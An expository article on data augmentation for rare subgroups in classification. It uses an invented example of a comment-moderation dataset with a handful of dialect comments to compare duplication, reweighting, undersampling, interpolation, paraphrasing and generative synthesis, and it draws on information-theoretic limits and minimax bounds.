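# Data augmentation for subgroups with very few examples: when resampling and paraphrasing fail, and the alternatives

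## Rare subgroups and the ways to enlarge their training data

Data augmentation adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set without collecting new data. The added examples may be copies of real ones, altered versions of them, or entirely artificial. One use of augmentation is to help a model with a rare subgroup, such as speakers of a dialect or patients of one small hospital, who supplied only a handful of the training examples. A classifier trained on everyone's data together often has its highest error rate on such subgroups. More real examples would help, but they can be slow and expensive to collect, so engineers turn to artificial ones.

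An invented example makes the techniques easier to compare. A company has 10,000 comments from its website, which human readers have labelled as abusive or not abusive. The company balanced the two labels, so exactly half of the comments are abusive. Twenty of the comments are in a regional dialect, and 5 of those 20 are abusive.

### Subgroups, classes and cells

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares an attribute (here, the dialect), and it may include examples with every label. A class is all the examples with one label. A cell is all the examples that share both a subgroup and a label. The comments fall into four cells.

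| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Other comments | 4,995 | 4,985 | 9,980 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The bottom row is perfectly balanced, but one cell is still almost empty. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, use the same four cells and separate two causes of a scarce cell. The subgroup may be small, or the label may be rarer inside the subgroup than outside it. A cell's share of the data is the subgroup's share multiplied by the label's rate within the subgroup. Dialect comments are 0.2% of the data and 25% of them are abusive, so abusive dialect comments are 0.05% of the data. Both causes apply here, since the subgroup is small and half of the other comments are abusive.

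Balanced classes can also contain very small subgroups in real data. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. It is the only one of the four standard benchmarks described in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) whose classes are balanced from the start. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divided each class by whether the pair contained a negation word such as "never". The smallest of the six resulting groups, entailment with negation, held 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. Entailment without negation has 67,376, according to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), which is 44 times as many, although the class as a whole makes up a third of the data.

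Sometimes nobody has recorded the attribute that defines a rare subgroup. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) gives the example of images that share a label but come from different types of scanner, one of them rare. Label counts may not reveal such a subgroup. In HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the largest class is only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) trained a language model on this dataset with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well. The model scored 65.1% overall but 54.3% on the worst of eight subgroups.

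### Imbalance and absolute scarcity

Imbalance means that one group or class has far fewer examples than another, whatever the absolute numbers. The usual measure is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives this among several others. Absolute scarcity means that a subgroup has too few examples to show how its members vary.

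Balancing two datasets by discarding comments from the larger group can leave different amounts of training data, even if their imbalance ratios are the same. A dataset with 1,000 abusive dialect comments and 100,000 others has a ratio of 100, and discarding 99,000 of the others leaves a balanced set of 2,000. A dataset with 5 abusive dialect comments and 500 others has the same ratio, but balancing it this way leaves ten comments.

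Zhao and colleagues also distinguish the two conditions, calling a dataset a small sample when its total size is far below what is standard for the application. By that definition, the 10,000 comments would probably not be a small sample. For a rare subgroup, however, the relevant count is the number of examples in its own cell. *A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future Trends* (2023) notes that a class can be a tiny fraction of a dataset and still have enough examples if the dataset is large enough.

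*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this. If a share *p* of *n* examples belongs to the rare class, the expected number of rare examples is *np*. The paper bounds the gap between a classifier's average loss on the rare examples in the training set and its true average loss on that class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as 1/√(*np*). The two datasets above have the same *p* but expected counts of 1,000 and 5, so at this rate the bound would be about 14 times looser for the second (the square root of 200). However, the theorem doesn't cover the second dataset, because a guarantee that holds with 90% probability requires an expected count of at least 24. The result concerns classes, but the same reasoning should carry over to a cell.

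Imbalance may do very little harm without scarcity. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised problem with four cells. They computed the best classifier for each training mixture directly from the underlying distributions, so scarcity could not arise. They tried 117,649 mixtures and scored each classifier on balanced test data. The even mixture scored 0.921, and the top tenth of mixtures, many of them lopsided, scored 0.918 or more.

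Ma and colleagues also consider a classifier with full knowledge of the distributions, but their result is less reassuring. Under certain conditions on where the two subgroups lie near the decision boundary, the gap between their true positive rates (the share of real positives that the classifier catches) grows at least in proportion to the amount by which the larger subgroup's share exceeds one half. So imbalance alone can cause harm, though it doesn't always. The dialect comments have both problems, and fixing the first may leave the second unchanged.

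The five examples may also be unrepresentative of their subgroup. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, warn that small samples can miss the less common kinds of member altogether, and that the way data is recorded can make this worse. In their example, small firms that go bankrupt tend to vanish from the records, so the bankruptcies that remain are unrepresentative. Similarly, if moderators had deleted the worst dialect comments before anyone copied the data, the five left would be the mild ones. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that this kind of distortion cannot be detected from the observed data alone.

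### Average loss and worst-group accuracy

Most training procedures minimise average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, write the average as a sum over groups,

average loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … ,

where *p* is a group's share of the data and *L* its own loss. For the comments this comes to 0.998 times the loss on ordinary comments plus 0.002 times the loss on dialect ones. A change to the model that put all 5 abusive dialect comments right and 6 ordinary comments wrong would lower the accuracy over the whole set.

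A classifier could label every dialect comment harmless, get everything else right, and be 99.95% accurate. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any subgroup, is meant to expose this failure. Many benchmarks, including those of Sagawa and colleagues, instead take the minimum over cells, which are combinations of subgroup and label, and call the cells "groups". The choice can change the result considerably. This classifier gets 15 of the 20 dialect comments right, so its worst subgroup scores 75%, but its worst cell, the harmful dialect comments, scores zero.

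Sagawa and colleagues measured the gap on three benchmarks, using standard neural networks trained to minimize average loss. In Waterbirds, the model classifies the type of bird in a photograph. The team composed these photographs so that most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, the model predicts the hair colour of celebrities.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest cell | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
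|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The models fitted the rare training examples even though the formula gives little weight to mistakes on them. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, but the models failed on new examples of the same kind.

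The models may have learned a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for about 95% of the training photographs, which leaves 240 to memorise. Memorising the 56 that show waterbirds on land does little to help a model classify new photographs of that kind. Subgroup size alone does not explain worst-group accuracy, which is lowest on CelebA even though its smallest subgroup has 1,387 examples.

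A model can learn a shortcut even when labels are balanced. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) analyse two groups, each with balanced labels. An irrelevant feature always agrees with the label in the larger group and always disagrees with it in the smaller one. If the larger group supplies 90% of the data, the feature's correlation with the label across both groups is 0.8. They prove that, for a model that minimises average loss, the smaller group's disadvantage never shrinks as the larger group's share rises.

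Pretraining has not removed the problem. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, a model pretrained on synthetic tables that classifies a new row by giving weight to similar labelled rows. In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the labelled rows, its accuracy was about 66% on average across the groups and about 31% on the worst group. Part of the reason is that the model classified minority rows mostly from other groups' examples. Rows from the same group received 0.97 of the weight for a typical majority row, but only 0.23 for a typical minority row. Averaged over five real tabular benchmarks, accuracy was 73.8% across groups and 47.9% on the worst group.

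One weakness of worst-group accuracy is that it often depends on very few test examples. In the MultiNLI evaluation that *UNMASK* (2026) reports, the hardest subgroup has 87 examples, so one more or one fewer correct answer changes the score by over a percentage point. Three different methods tied exactly on this subgroup, each averaging 67 correct answers. With only 5 test examples, each answer would change the score by 20 points.

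### What each technique would add

Suppose the company decides to fill every cell to the size of the largest, an approach that Ma and colleagues analyse under the name of full balancing. The abusive dialect cell needs 4,990 more comments, or 998 for each real one. Let one of the 5 read "Shut thi gob, tha gormless lump". Here is what each technique might put beside it:

- Duplication adds the same comment again, word for word. Reweighting has much the same effect: the comment stays single, and its loss counts 999 times.
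- Interpolation, of which SMOTE is the best-known method, works on comments in numerical form and adds points on the line between two of them. If two of the 5 had the coordinates (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5), a new point a quarter of the way along would be (0.3, 0.8). No actual sentence need correspond to it.
- Paraphrase augmentation adds a reworded version under the old label, perhaps "Shut thi trap, tha brainless lump". A tool that knows only the standard language might offer "Be quiet, you stupid oaf".
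- Generative synthesis adds a comment sampled from a model of the data. A model fitted to the 5 alone would mostly reshuffle their words. A large pretrained language model might write "Give over, tha mardy sod", with a word for "sulky" that appears in none of the 5.

Each of these additions brings the cell to 4,995 examples, but their contents differ greatly. The copy adds nothing new. Using the interpolated point means assuming that whatever lies between two abusive comments is also abusive. "Brainless" came from the rewording tool's synonyms, and the standard-language version has lost the dialect it was meant to represent. "Mardy" came from other people's writing and is useful only if speakers of this dialect use the word that way.

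Examples made from the 5 comments alone give the model no more information about the dialect than those comments do. Evaluating a technique therefore means identifying what its new examples contain that the 5 comments did not, and where that information came from.

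## Why the number of real examples sets a limit

A short argument suggests that augmentation can never replace real examples. Applied to the five abusive dialect comments, it runs as follows:

1. The five comments contain all the information the company has about how speakers of this dialect write abuse.
2. The augmentation tool makes its new comments from those five and a supply of random numbers.
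3. No way of processing data, random or not, increases the information it carries about its source.
4. The classifier already learns everything that the five comments can teach it.

If all of this is true, adding 4,990 synthetic comments cannot improve the classifier. Apart from the statement about processing, which is a theorem, these are assumptions about a particular project and can be false.

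### The data-processing inequality

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let W stand for the facts about how dialect speakers write abuse, D for the five real comments and S for the synthetic ones. If the tool has nothing to work with except D and random numbers, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D).

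Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a two-line proof for model training, and the same steps work for synthetic examples. The information in D and S together can be added up in either order:

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S).

The term I(W; S | D) is the information about W that the synthetic comments add to the real ones. It is zero because the tool had no other source. So the real and synthetic comments together hold exactly as much information about W as the real ones alone. Since I(W; D | S) cannot be negative, the synthetic comments alone hold at most that much.

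Adding randomness doesn't change this. A tool that swaps words at random might produce "mardy", but the five comments would give no reason to think it a better guess than any other word.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a similar result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. Synthetic examples drawn from a distribution that depends only on the sample add no Fisher information. They compare the practice to the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples a dataset with replacement, where drawing more bootstrap samples does not shrink the standard error.

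Suppose four of the five comments contain the word "tha", and the company wants to know how common the word is in dialect abuse. The estimate is 80%, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If the company copies the comments until it has 4,995 in total, the estimate is still 80%, but the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. This smaller error is wrong because the formula applies only to independent comments, and the copies add no information about the dialect.

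The inequality also permits losses, which can build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Li and colleagues describe a model that had to infer the requirements for chatbot replies and judge whether the replies met them. They retrained it several times on its own judgements, keeping the replies the same. It accepted fewer replies each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

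### Bootstrapped and external augmentation

The five comments are often not the only source of information. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) distinguish bootstrapped augmentation, where the synthetic data comes from the training set, from external augmentation, where it comes from something else, such as another hospital's records, a pretrained model or expert knowledge. They argue that bootstrapped augmentation may smooth a classifier's decision boundary but "cannot add new information" about the population on which the model will be used.

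Whether a technique is bootstrapped or external depends on where its information comes from. Duplication and SMOTE are bootstrapped. Paraphrasing is usually external, because the synonyms come from a thesaurus or a language model. A generator is bootstrapped if it was fitted only to the company's comments, but external if the same architecture was pretrained on web text.

With an external source, I(W; S | D) can be greater than zero. It measures how much information the source adds about the dialect beyond the five comments. That may still be nothing, as with the standard-language paraphrase "Be quiet, you stupid oaf". Outside information can also enter after generation. If a dialect speaker reads the synthetic comments and deletes the unnatural ones, their choices add information, even if every comment was a reshuffling of the original five. Li and colleagues call such a pipeline "information-open".

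Kulynych and colleagues give a medical imaging study by Ktena and colleagues as an example of external augmentation. Ktena's team trained image generators on outside collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier would be used, then generated images of patient groups that were rare in the labelled data. Classifiers trained on both real and generated images performed more consistently across groups and generalised better to new clinical sites. Kulynych and colleagues attribute these gains to the outside images. A hospital would still need labelled real cases from its own patients to check for the same benefit.

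For a rare subgroup, the distinction between the two cases is less clear. The company's training set also contains 9,980 comments that are not in the dialect. A generator fitted to all 10,000 comments is bootstrapped, but the five comments are not its only source. It could add useful information from the other comments to the synthetic dialect ones, such as the fact that threats are abusive in any dialect. However, a classifier trained on all 10,000 comments has access to the same information without the generator.

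### Helping a learner use what it has

The inequality limits information, not accuracy. It would show that augmentation is useless only if classifiers already learned everything in the real examples, which real classifiers don't do.

Suppose three of the five abusive comments happen to be in capitals, while all fifteen harmless dialect comments are in lower case. A classifier might learn that capitals indicate abuse in this dialect. The company could include every dialect comment in both capitals and lower case, with its original label, so that capitals no longer predict the label among those comments.

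*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) studies transformations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged, a property called invariance. Training on all the transformed versions of an example averages the loss over them. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) separates the variance of the estimated loss into variation between versions of the same example, which averaging removes, and variation between different examples. If the loss on an insult is 0.2 in lower case and 0.8 in capitals, the average is 0.5 however the writer typed it. Variation between different insults remains, and with only five of them it is probably the larger problem.

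Chen and colleagues prove that augmentation of this kind can produce more precise estimates than ordinary maximum likelihood, beyond what the Fisher information would seem to allow. I think this only appears to contradict the theorem of Dale and colleagues, because that theorem takes the range of possible distributions as given, whereas an engineer who declares capitals irrelevant has ruled some of them out. The engineer supplies the extra information by choosing the transformation. Dale and colleagues themselves describe augmentation as a way to encode prior knowledge, and give rotated images as an example.

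That person may be wrong. Chen and colleagues find that when the invariance is only approximate, averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias that depends on how far the transformed data differ from the original. If dialect speakers do use capitals more when they are being abusive, the extra copies would hide a useful clue.

Augmentation can also help by regularising, which means pushing a model towards smoother or less extreme patterns. In the earlier example, "tha" appears in four of the five comments. A generator that smooths its estimates might in effect count one extra comment with the word and one without, and so use "tha" in 5/7, or 71%, of the comments it generates. This is closer to the true share than the raw 80% if the true share is 60%, but further from it if the true share is 90%.

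Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, found a substantial gain of this type in chemistry. They simulated the fluctuating energy gap between two electronic states of a molecule for 0.1 nanoseconds and trained a generator on the result. Statistics computed from its synthetic data were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation. They also prove that synthetic data from such a generator carry no added information, so the benefit must come from smoothing. They split the expected squared error of an estimate into three parts:

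error = sampling noise + variation from training the generator + bias².

Drawing more synthetic data removes only the sampling noise, and the accuracy did level off. If the generator only resamples the real data, the error cannot fall below that of the real data alone. The result shows that bootstrapped augmentation can be as useful as several times the real data its generator was trained on, but the conditions were favourable because Huang and colleagues had a long series of measurements of a single quantity that varied regularly. Five comments with different words and grammar give a generator much less to smooth.

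A more fundamental objection is that the inequality ignores how much computation a learner needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, but no real learner could work out those moves just by reading the rules. The paper therefore argues that computation can create information for a learner with limited resources.

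They support this with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. The model learned the pattern quickly under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving as training went on under a third. All three datasets came from equally short programs, but only the third contained much structure for the model to learn.

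This is a good objection to the claim that synthetic data is always worthless, but I doubt it helps much with the dialect. The rules of chess determine the value of every move, but the company can't use five comments to work out what other speakers would write, however much computing it does.

The gains from all these routes seem small for ordinary oversampling. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, tested 91 methods with three types of classifier and compared each method with the best of three simple alternatives: leaving the data unchanged, giving the rare class more weight, or moving the probability threshold at which the classifier predicts it. The median improvement in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was below 0.01. Most methods also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. These tests concern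 rare classes, mostly in tabular data, so they are weak evidence about paraphrases from a language model.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves a limit that depends on the number of examples. In its setting, each example has one of two labels and a single feature, a number between 0 and 1. The training data contain n_min examples from a minority group and n_maj from a majority group, and the algorithm knows which group each example belongs to. Half of the test examples come from each group. The underlying probabilities change only gradually with the feature, so each example gives some information about others with similar feature values.

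The excess risk of a classifier is its expected error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Chatterji and colleagues study the minimax excess risk, which is the lowest excess risk that any algorithm can achieve on its own worst-case distribution.

They first consider label shift, where the two groups are the two classes. They prove that

minimax excess risk ≥ 1/(600 n_min^(1/3)).

The size of the majority class does not affect the bound. Suppose the company trained a classifier on the dialect comments alone, with the 5 abusive ones as the minority class and the 15 harmless ones as the majority. The bound would be about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Halving it would take 40 abusive comments, eight times as many, while adding a million harmless ones would not change it.

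A classifier has to compare the two classes at each value of the feature. Suppose the company knows that the density of harmless comments at 0.7 is exactly 1, but the density of abusive comments there could be 0.9 or 1.1. The better label is "harmless" if it is 0.9 and "abusive" if it is 1.1. The company can't find out which it is by collecting more harmless comments.

The theorem covers every procedure that turns the training set into a classifier, including one that first generates synthetic examples from that set, so bootstrapped augmentation cannot beat the bound. Augmentation that uses an external source can beat it if the source contains information about the true density.

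Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained to tell cats from dogs. They started with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs, and used 80% of them for training. Adding only dog images raised accuracy by about 6%. Adding only cat images produced little or no gain, and sometimes a loss. Adding both in the original proportion was less than 2% better than adding dog images alone. The networks had no pretraining, so the dog images were their only source of information about dogs.

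### When larger groups can help

The result is different when each group contains both labels. Chatterji and colleagues call this setting group-covariate shift. They assume that a comment with given features is equally likely to be abusive in either group, and that the groups differ only in how often those features occur. This assumption would be false if dialect speakers used "daft" fondly and everyone else used it as an insult.

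How much the majority can help depends on the overlap τ between the groups' feature distributions. It is 0 if they have no features in common and 1 if they are identical. Equivalently, τ is the sum of two error rates for the best possible dialect detector: the share of dialect comments it misses and the share of other comments it wrongly flags. The bound is

minimax excess risk ≥ 1/(200 (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3)).

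For 20 dialect comments and, in round numbers, 10,000 others, it works out as follows.

| Overlap τ | n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ | Lower bound on excess risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.15 |
| 0.002 | 60 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1,038 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10,020 | 0.02 |

With no overlap, the other comments contribute nothing. With an overlap of 0.1, they account for 1,000 of the 1,038.

Chatterji and colleagues think that the groups in real datasets are unlikely to overlap enough for this to matter. Their formula seems less discouraging to me when the imbalance is extreme, because the majority examples start to matter once τ is comparable to n_min/n_maj, which is only 0.002 here. But a distinctive dialect could be so easy to recognise that the overlap is even smaller. And a lower bound leaves room for improvement without supplying a method that achieves it.

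They give a method for the case of little overlap. It undersamples by discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size. It then divides the feature's range into about n_min^(1/3) intervals and predicts the most common label in each. For 20 dialect comments, that means about three intervals. Using more would leave too few examples in each, while using fewer would group comments that need different labels. The method's excess risk is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3). No algorithm can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on this bound under label shift, or under group shift with little overlap.

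The theorem limits only what can be guaranteed. It shows that every algorithm does at least this badly on some distribution that meets the assumptions, but the dialect comments may not follow such a distribution. If one word appeared in all the abusive comments and none of the harmless ones, five examples might be enough. The bounds are also far too small to explain the failures seen on benchmarks, where worst-group accuracy can be tens of points below the average. They are more useful for showing which examples matter and how slowly the guarantee improves as those examples accumulate.

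The theorem also does not show that undersampling is the best choice for a particular dataset. Chatterji and colleagues compared undersampling with the best competing method, using published results from Cao and colleagues for the two CIFAR image datasets and from Idrissi and colleagues for the rest, including CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Dataset | Accuracy measured | Best competing method | Undersampling |
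|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | Overall | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | Overall | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 72.0% | 71.8% |

Undersampling beats the best competitor on Waterbirds and comes close on two of the other three worst-group benchmarks, but it trails by 9.1 points on MultiNLI. The amount of discarded data alone doesn't explain this gap. Cutting all six MultiNLI groups to the size of the smallest would leave about 4% of the training pairs, but undersampling on CelebA keeps only about 3% and trails by 1.3 points. More likely, what a model learns about entailment and contradiction from the larger MultiNLI groups also applies to the rare pairs, so discarding data from those groups removes information that the small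 groups can't replace.

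## Duplicating, reweighting and discarding examples

The simplest ways to give a rare subgroup more weight in training create no new examples. Random oversampling draws examples from the subgroup with replacement and adds the copies to the training set until the subgroup reaches a chosen size. Loss weighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the loss on each subgroup example by a fixed number. Undersampling deletes randomly chosen examples from the larger groups. None of these methods adds information from outside the training set, so anything the classifier learns from them about abuse in the dialect comes from the company's own comments.

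### The loss they have in common

Suppose the company wants dialect comments and other comments to count equally. It can repeat each of the 20 dialect comments until it appears 499 times, multiply each one's loss by 499, or delete 9,960 of the 9,980 other comments. Dividing each group's term in the average loss by twice its share of the data gives

0.998 × L_other/(2 × 0.998) + 0.002 × L_dialect/(2 × 0.002) = ½ L_other + ½ L_dialect.

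Deleting comments until the groups are the same size produces the same two halves. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) proves that weighting and undersampling have the same expected loss for any data distribution, loss function and number of groups, so the same models are best for both. This also holds for duplication, which changes the loss in the same way as weighting.

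Expected loss is an average over an unlimited supply of data, and on a real dataset the methods give different results. Undersampling leaves the company with 40 comments. In a simulation by Welfert and colleagues, where each rare cell held 1/64 of the data, undersampling had a higher worst-group error than weighting at the smallest sample sizes, but the difference disappeared as the data grew. When they retrained only the last layer of a network on CelebA, the worst-group error was 56.7% with no balancing, 21.7% with weighting and 19.3% with undersampling.

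Duplication and weighting can also differ in practice, because networks learn from small random batches. With weighting and batches of 32 comments, about 94% of batches would contain no dialect comment, and most of the others would contain just one, counted 499 times as heavily as a standard comment. After duplication, a typical batch has about 16 dialect comments, so the training steps are steadier.

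All three methods also magnify mistakes in the labels. If a moderator mislabelled one of the 5 abusive comments, a fifth of that cell's weight goes to the mislabelled comment. In *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, a follow-up on label noise, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025) observe that weighting and undersampling rely heavily on well-labelled subgroups.

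### How many examples the weighted data are worth

The average of *n* independent numbers, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If the numbers have weights *w*, the variance of the weighted average is σ²Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)². The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

Twenty of the comments have a weight of 499, and the other 9,980 have a weight of 1. The weights sum to 19,960 and their squares to 4,990,000, so the effective sample size is 19,960²/4,990,000, or about 80. The company has 10,000 comments, but its estimate of the balanced loss is about as precise as one from 80.

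When two groups have equal total weight, the formula simplifies to 4*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). With 20 dialect comments, the result cannot exceed 80, however many ordinary comments the company adds. Undersampling gives 40. If the company weights all four cells equally, to balance labels as well as subgroups, the result is about 60, and the 5 abusive dialect comments account for three quarters of the remaining variance.

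The formula assumes that the loss has the same variance in every group. It also measures how precisely the loss is estimated, not how accurate the classifier is. With weighting, the classifier can still learn from all 10,000 comments what an insult looks like in general, which is an advantage over undersampling, but one that is easy to overrate. Welfert and colleagues give an error bound for weighting that shrinks with the total number of examples, while their bound for undersampling shrinks only with the size of the smallest group. But the first bound leaves out a constant that grows as the rare group's share falls, and in their simulation the methods converged at similar rates.

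### When a network fits every example

Weights matter most when a model can't fit every training example. A straight line can't pass through every point on a curve, for example, so the weights determine which points it fits best. A large neural network can often fit every training example, and then the weights matter less.

The usual loss for classification shows what happens then. Let *m* be the margin, meaning how strongly the model favours the correct label. Once *m* is fairly large, the loss is close to e^(−*m*). Multiplying it by 499 gives

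499 e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − 6.2)),

because the natural logarithm of 499 is about 6.2. The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting 6.2 from the margin. Early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2, this is a large change. But a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, and once the margins reach the hundreds, 6.2 hardly matters. For linear models on data that a line can separate, Soudry and colleagues proved that training approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Its position depends only on where the examples lie. A copy lies exactly where the original does, so duplication can't move it.

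Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and varied the weights from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, slightly more than networks with identical weights but different random starting points (78%). Discarding images from one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

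Later work has mostly explained and qualified this result. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of how weights interact with gradient descent. Others changed the loss itself. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resampling methods, reports that Cao and colleagues required wider margins for rare classes, while Menon and colleagues adjusted the model's scores by class frequency. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another alternative, importance tempering, which Lu and colleagues designed for networks with more parameters than they need.

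Weighting also had more effect in the original experiments than their main finding suggests. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits the growth of the scores, restored some of the weights' effect. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to fade. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. If a company fine-tuned a language model on its comments for a few passes, the weights would probably have an effect.

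### Memorised copies

Besides the problem of fading weights, a network can fit a rare example for the wrong reason. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an artificial problem from Sagawa and colleagues (2020). Each example has a spurious feature that usually matches the label, a core feature that is harder to learn but nearly always matches the label, and 1,200 noise features. A classifier trained in the ordinary way used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised each exception by its noise, so it failed on new exceptions.

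In the comment "Shut thi gob, tha gormless lump", the noise might be the word "gormless". If the word appears nowhere else in the data, a network can classify this comment correctly by learning that "gormless" indicates abuse. This teaches it nothing about other insults, and adding 498 more copies of the comment wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same word.

In the artificial problem, undersampling removed the link between the spurious feature and the label, and the classifier relied on the core feature instead. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment. Results on real benchmarks were similar. Idrissi and colleagues averaged worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments and obtained 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% when they sampled every group equally often and 78.8% with undersampling.

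Even ordinary training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, compared with 60.0% in those of Sagawa and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from model selection, since Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the benchmark average fell by 17.2 points for equal sampling and by 10.4 for undersampling.

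This weakens the evidence for very rare subgroups. The smallest training subgroup in Waterbirds has only 56 photographs, but Welfert and colleagues note that the validation set is balanced, so combinations that are rare in training are not rare there. The company has no second, balanced set of dialect comments. The networks in these tests were also pretrained on other images or text, which gave them information that balancing did not provide.

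Copies can also make test results misleading. If the company duplicates its comments before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every dialect comment in the test set will also be in the training set, and a model that has memorised it will seem to perform very well. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* reports a simulation with entirely random data, where no classifier can beat chance. Models performed at chance level when SMOTE oversampling was applied after the split, but seemed to perform much better when it was applied before. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample before splitting.

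### Why throwing data away can help

Undersampling can change a maximum-margin boundary by removing some of the examples that determine it, whereas reweighting leaves the boundary unchanged. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) explains when removing examples helps.

In a hypothetical problem with one feature, the majority class has 9,980 examples centred on −4 and the minority class has 20 centred on 4. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, the fairest boundary is at 0. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority one. The highest of the 9,980 majority examples is typically about 3.85 above the class mean, at −0.15, while the lowest of the 20 minority examples is only about 1.87 below its class mean, at 2.13. The boundary therefore falls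 near 0.99, on the minority side of 0, and misclassifies about 0.13% of new minority examples, compared with 0.003% for a boundary at 0.

The larger class has pushed the boundary away only because it has more chances to produce an extreme example. Cutting it to 20 examples makes the typical extremes equal and brings the boundary back to 0 on average, although the boundary from any single sample of 20 will be somewhat off. When each class is a mixture of a large and a small group, the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it, and undersampling corrects this too.

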